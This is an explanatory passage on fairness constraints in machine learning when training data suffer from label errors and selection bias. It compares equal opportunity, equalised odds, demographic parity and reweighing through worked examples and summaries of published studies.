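Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equalised odds and with a simple reweighting. The reweighting gives the disadvantaged group's recorded positives more weight, so that positives make up the same share of both groups. The table shows whether each remedy can recover the best classifier. Equal opportunity and equalised odds can recover it only under conditions like those above.

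| | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails once labels are wrong, because ill people mislabelled as healthy count as false alarms when the classifier flags them. In the villages' records, the best classifier appears to wrongly flag 180 of 600 people labelled healthy, or 30%, compared with 20% in the town.

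Reweighting happens to work in the villages example, but it can fail when selection and noise have canceling effects on a group's recorded positive rate. Suppose a group has 300 ill people, whom the best classifier identifies perfectly, and 900 healthy ones. Only a third of the healthy people enter the data, and half of the ill people are recorded as healthy. The records then show 150 positives among 600 people, or 25%, which is the true rate. The other group's rate is also 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But the ill people have 150 positive labels and 150 negative ones, so if β, the share of ill people recorded as healthy, rises slightly above one half, the classifier calls the whole group healthy. The equal opportunity constraint still works in this case.

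Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from the data. In the villages' records the best classifier flags 300 of 750 people, or 40%, compared with 50% in the town, so the constraint excludes it. If people are only mislabelled, nobody is removed from the data and the best classifier still flags half of each group. Blum and Stangl describe similar trouble in this case, which seems too pessimistic.

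Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. Even the example that Blum and Stangl use to show that parity fails meets these conditions. Both results can hold only if the two papers measure parity over different populations. The best classifier flags 50% of all 1,000 villagers, including those missing from the records. A health service can measure parity this way if it knows the features of its untested patients, because demographic parity does not require labels.

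### Limits of the guarantee

Sharma and Deshpande also explain why a constraint can do the work of known error rates. If p is the true rate for people with certain features, the recorded rate in the disadvantaged group is

(1 − β)p / [p + (e₀/e₁)(1 − p)]

The recorded rate rises with the true rate p, so the records still rank the group's members correctly, and only the cut-off is wrong. In the villages, a true rate of 50% appears as 20% in the records. The developer can use the fairness constraint to move the group's cut-off without knowing β, e₀ or e₁.

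They prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also prove that the conditions remain sufficient when the best classifier's error rate varies between people, as long as it stays below a limit under one half. For arbitrary data, they let the classifier decline to judge uncertain cases. With a limit of 0.2, it would skip everyone whose true risk is between 20% and 80%, and the guarantee covers only the people it does classify. The best such classifier must also satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels.

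Another theorem covers any family of classifiers but allows much less selection. It assumes that the best classifier stays best after small changes of relative size ε to the data, and it requires e₁ to be within a fraction ε of e₀. If ε is 0.05 and the disadvantaged group is a fifth of the population, ill and healthy people must enter the data at nearly the same rate, and if everyone enters, β can be at most 0.25.

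All of these results require that the disadvantaged group's labels contain no false positives. Suppose 10% of the healthy people in the villages' records are labelled ill. The recorded positives are then 130 people with the symptom and 70 without. The best classifier finds only 65% of them, compared with 80% in the town, so it violates the constraint. To reach 80%, a classifier would have to flag 43% of the villagers without the symptom, most of whom are healthy.

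The theory also gives no minimum number of records. If only 30 people in the disadvantaged group had positive labels, the standard error of the share of them that a classifier finds would be about 7 percentage points, so the developer would be matching the groups on a very uncertain estimate.

### Weights from a model of the biased labeller

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the person who assigns the labels tries to be accurate but has a certain amount of bias, so the recorded rates are as close to the true ones as that bias allows. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness standard.

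For demographic parity, Jiang and Nachum's model implies that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by one constant within each group. If Z is the factor that restores the true odds, the developer gives the group's recorded positives a weight of Z/(1 + Z) and its recorded negatives a weight of 1/(1 + Z). Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people. To find the weights, the developer trains a classifier and compares the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, the developer raises the weight of its positives, and if it is too high, lowers it, then repeats the process. The method changes no labels, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

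The method does not fit every kind of label error. Suppose every villager is in the records and the only fault is that 40% of the ill are recorded as healthy. The recorded illness rates are 48% for people with the symptom and 12% for those without. Restoring the true rates of 80% and 20% requires multiplying the odds by 4.3 for people with the symptom and by 1.8 for the others. A single factor of 2.8 brings the villages' average up to the town's 50%, but it gives rates of 72% and 28%. These rates lead to the right yes-or-no predictions, but they are too close together.

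Jiang and Nachum treat the people in the data as a sample of the population, so their model has no selection. But selection on the true label multiplies the odds by a constant factor. If half of the ill villagers are missing and the labels are correct, the recorded odds are half the true odds everywhere, and a factor of 2 would restore them. The loop may not find this factor, because it checks parity on the people in the data.

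### Separate noise rates for each group

Another approach keeps the noise-corrected loss but gives each group its own α and β. This suits data in which one group's labels are less reliable, as under disparate censorship, though it still assumes that error rates are constant within each group. The developer also has to correct the fairness constraint, because errors in the recorded labels distort the measured rates, as the villages' false positives did. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows in theory and experiment that enforcing parity without accounting for such noise can do harm, and it offers two training methods that account for it. The experiments used labels that the researchers had corrupted themselves. The correction addresses wrong labels but does not account for people missing from the data.

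### Which measure fits which fault

Data collected from a fair world can violate a fairness standard that the world itself meets. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) imagine a fair world distorted by a biased process and ask whether applying a fairness measure to the distorted data can recover the original fair world.

They consider two versions of the fair world. In one, the groups have equal true rates. In the other, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same true rate whatever their group, though the groups' overall rates may differ. They then add either label errors or selection to each fair world, at rates that depend only on the group and the true label. They suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case of selection. The tax administration chose families for fraud audits using a system whose data relied heavily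 on tips from citizens, who may have reported people of other nationalities more readily.

The records can contradict the developer's assumptions. In one of their toy data sets, every man with a doctorate has a positive label, no man with a bachelor's degree has one, and 71% of men have one overall. Label errors at a constant rate would have moved the rates for these two degrees away from 100% or 0%, so the men's labels must be correct and their true rate is 71%. Among women, the highest recorded rate is two thirds, for those with doctorates. Errors therefore turned at most a third of the women's positives into negatives, and their overall recorded rate of 27% means a true rate of at most 41%. Label errors cannot have produced these data if men and women have the same true rate overall. But the data do fit label errors in a world where men and women with the same degree have the same true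 rate, because the women's recorded rates at the three degree levels (0, 1/2 and 2/3) are exactly two thirds of the men's (0, 3/4 and 1).

In *How to be Fair?* (2024), a follow-up discussion paper, Favier and Calders summarise the four combinations as follows.

| | Can the records contradict it? | Do the true rates look fair on the recorded cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal group rates, label errors | Yes | Yes |
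| Equal group rates, selection | No | No |
| Same features, same rate, label errors | Yes | Yes |
| Same features, same rate, selection | Yes | Yes |

Equal group rates and selection bias are the difficult combination. Suppose again that half of the ill villagers are missing and all labels are correct. The records contain 300 villagers with the symptom (200 ill, 100 healthy) and 450 without it (50 ill, 400 healthy). The correct forecasts, 80% and 20%, average 44% over these people, compared with 50% in the town, so a perfect model shows a gap of 6 points. A developer who raises the weight of the villages' positives until the gap closes needs a factor of 2.9 instead of the correct 2, and gets forecasts of 85% and 27%.

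Kamiran and Calders's "reweighing" avoids most of this overshoot because it balances the labels in the training data instead of the model's forecasts. It weights each combination of group and label so that positives make up the same share of every group. In this example that share is 1,750 of 3,750, or 46.7%, and a flexible model then forecasts 78% and 18% in both places. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing exactly reverses selection on the label if the data set as a whole still has the true share of positives. That share has fallen from 50% to 46.7%, so both forecasts are slightly low.

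This analysis explains the results of a simulation that Wick and colleagues published in 2019. They generated fair data, added increasing amounts of label error or selection, and scored several models on fair test data. Under label errors, penalising the gap between groups improved both fairness and accuracy. Under selection, models that enforced parity on the selected data overcorrected. The model that still performed well measured the gap on a separate sample drawn without selection, which needed no labels.

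In tests on artificial data, averaged over ten runs, Favier and colleagues found only partial support for their theory. As predicted, a method that enforces parity during training did best under label errors and struggled under selection, but reweighing did worse under selection than the theory implied. They suspect that the random forest they used, a classifier that averages many decision trees, responds weakly to weights.

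### Experiments with injected bias

Real data rarely come with both biased and fair labels. In *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) therefore took real data with little difference between groups, treated them as fair, and added bias. They tested three remedies. Their larger study, *No evaluation without fair representation* (2026), tested eight on three sets of education records, using models that predicted which students would pass. One set has 649 students taking a Portuguese course. The other two are from the Open University, one with 7,040 students, 82% of them men, and one with 7,632 students, 12% of them men.

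The researchers added one bias at a time, at strengths from 0 to 1. For label errors, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores, with some random variation, and recalculated who passed. This mainly fails students who had only just passed, so the noise depends on the features and is harder than class-conditional noise. They produced selection in three ways, by removing members of the disadvantaged group at random, by removing mostly its low scorers (self-selection), and by removing its passes and the other group's fails (malicious selection).

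Label errors severely damaged accuracy and fairness. Random removal did almost no harm beyond shrinking the data. The other two kinds of selection had little effect on the large data sets unless the bias was extreme, but they did considerable harm when the researchers kept only 9 of the 17 features. With weak features, the models relied more on group membership.

The table summarises how several remedies for a random forest performed on fair test data.

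| | Label errors | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
| Changing training labels to reach parity | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Removing the group feature | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
| Changing predictions to reach parity | Nearly restored the fair result | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
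| Changing predictions to reach equal opportunity | Mixed | Added unfairness | Mixed |

These results largely match the theory of Favier and colleagues. Parity on the recorded cases is a good target under label errors but a bad one under selection. Reweighing worked under selection with a random forest, which counts against Favier and colleagues' explanation for its weak result. Removing the group feature did well partly because the group had almost no relation to passing in the original data.

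The equal opportunity row does not directly test Blum and Stangl's result, because the method adjusts a model after training, and Legast and colleagues left out methods that apply a constraint during training. The method changes only uncertain predictions, always in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Under self-selection this makes matters worse, because the disadvantaged students who remain in the data already look too strong.

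They also scored every model on biased test data. When the first Open University set had label errors, the two methods that performed best on fair labels scored poorly on the biased ones, while three others scored well on the biased labels but lost much accuracy on the fair ones. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports a similar reversal among five methods for choosing which cases to label next. The method with the smallest gender gap in accuracy on the observed labels had the largest gap on the true target.

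### Both faults at once

Fewer experiments combine selection bias with label noise. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used five tabular datasets of personal data and two medical image datasets. They removed up to 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, flipped up to 100% of its positive labels, and varied how well the other features predicted group membership. They trained each model ten times and tested it on data without the injected bias. Under-representation contributed less to discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label errors could do far more harm when combined with features that revealed group membership.

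This does not show that selection is harmless, because they removed people at random within the group, which leaves its proportion of positives unchanged, whereas Blum and Stangl's model removes positives and negatives at different rates. The test sets also keep their original labels. In the Compas court data, those labels describe recorded reoffending, so they have the faults of any arrest record.

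*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) tested selection that changes a group's share of positives. It raised the selection factor from 1.01 to 1.1 while holding label error rates fixed at 25% for one kind of error and 5% for the other, with the two rates swapped between the groups. Group peer loss, the noise correction from the sepsis comparison, performed worse under this selection than under label errors alone. The two noise corrections had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than the two fairness methods, but violated the fairness standard more. The paper's own method performed best overall, though a factor of at most 1.1 is mild compared with the villages example, where selection halves the odds of illness.

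Some newer methods choose which examples to train on. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares its method with others on image datasets, including two of faces, at label-bias levels of 0.2 and 0.4. The comparison varies only the label errors, so it gives no evidence on selection bias. *FairSelect* (2026) tested combinations of fairness remedies on synthetic and clinical data. Combinations generally improved fairness more on average than single remedies did, but the effects depended heavily on the setting.

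### When the true rates differ

The assumption of equal true rates may be false. Estimated rates of Alzheimer's disease, for example, differ widely between groups, and a method that forced them to be equal would erase a real difference. Blum and Stangl concede that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but they reply that bias also arises where evidence supports it, such as when groups commit a crime at similar rates but police arrest them at very different rates.

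Besides equal true rates, their theorem requires the best classifier to flag the same share of each group and be equally accurate in both. Suppose all records are complete and correct, but only 30% of the villagers have the symptom, against 50% in the town. The risk of illness is still 80% with the symptom and 20% without it. The best classifier finds 63% of the ill people in the villages and 80% in the town. To equalise these shares, it must either flag many healthy villagers or miss more ill people in the town. Either way, it makes about 190 more mistakes among the 4,000 patients, on top of the 800 it would make without the constraint.

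Favier and Calders also warn that a model that satisfies parity may have lost its original bias or merely gained a different one, and the parity measure cannot distinguish these cases. They call it unrealistic to assume, as they do, that bias does not depend on the features. For example, an employer may reject applicants with foreign-sounding names more often than others from the same minority, and police who patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily collect more data on the people who live there.

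A developer can also use any outside estimate of each group's true rate instead of assuming that the rates are equal, as in the Alzheimer's study by Tran and colleagues. The developer then sets the weights or cut-offs to target different rates for different groups, and the result depends on how accurate the estimates are.
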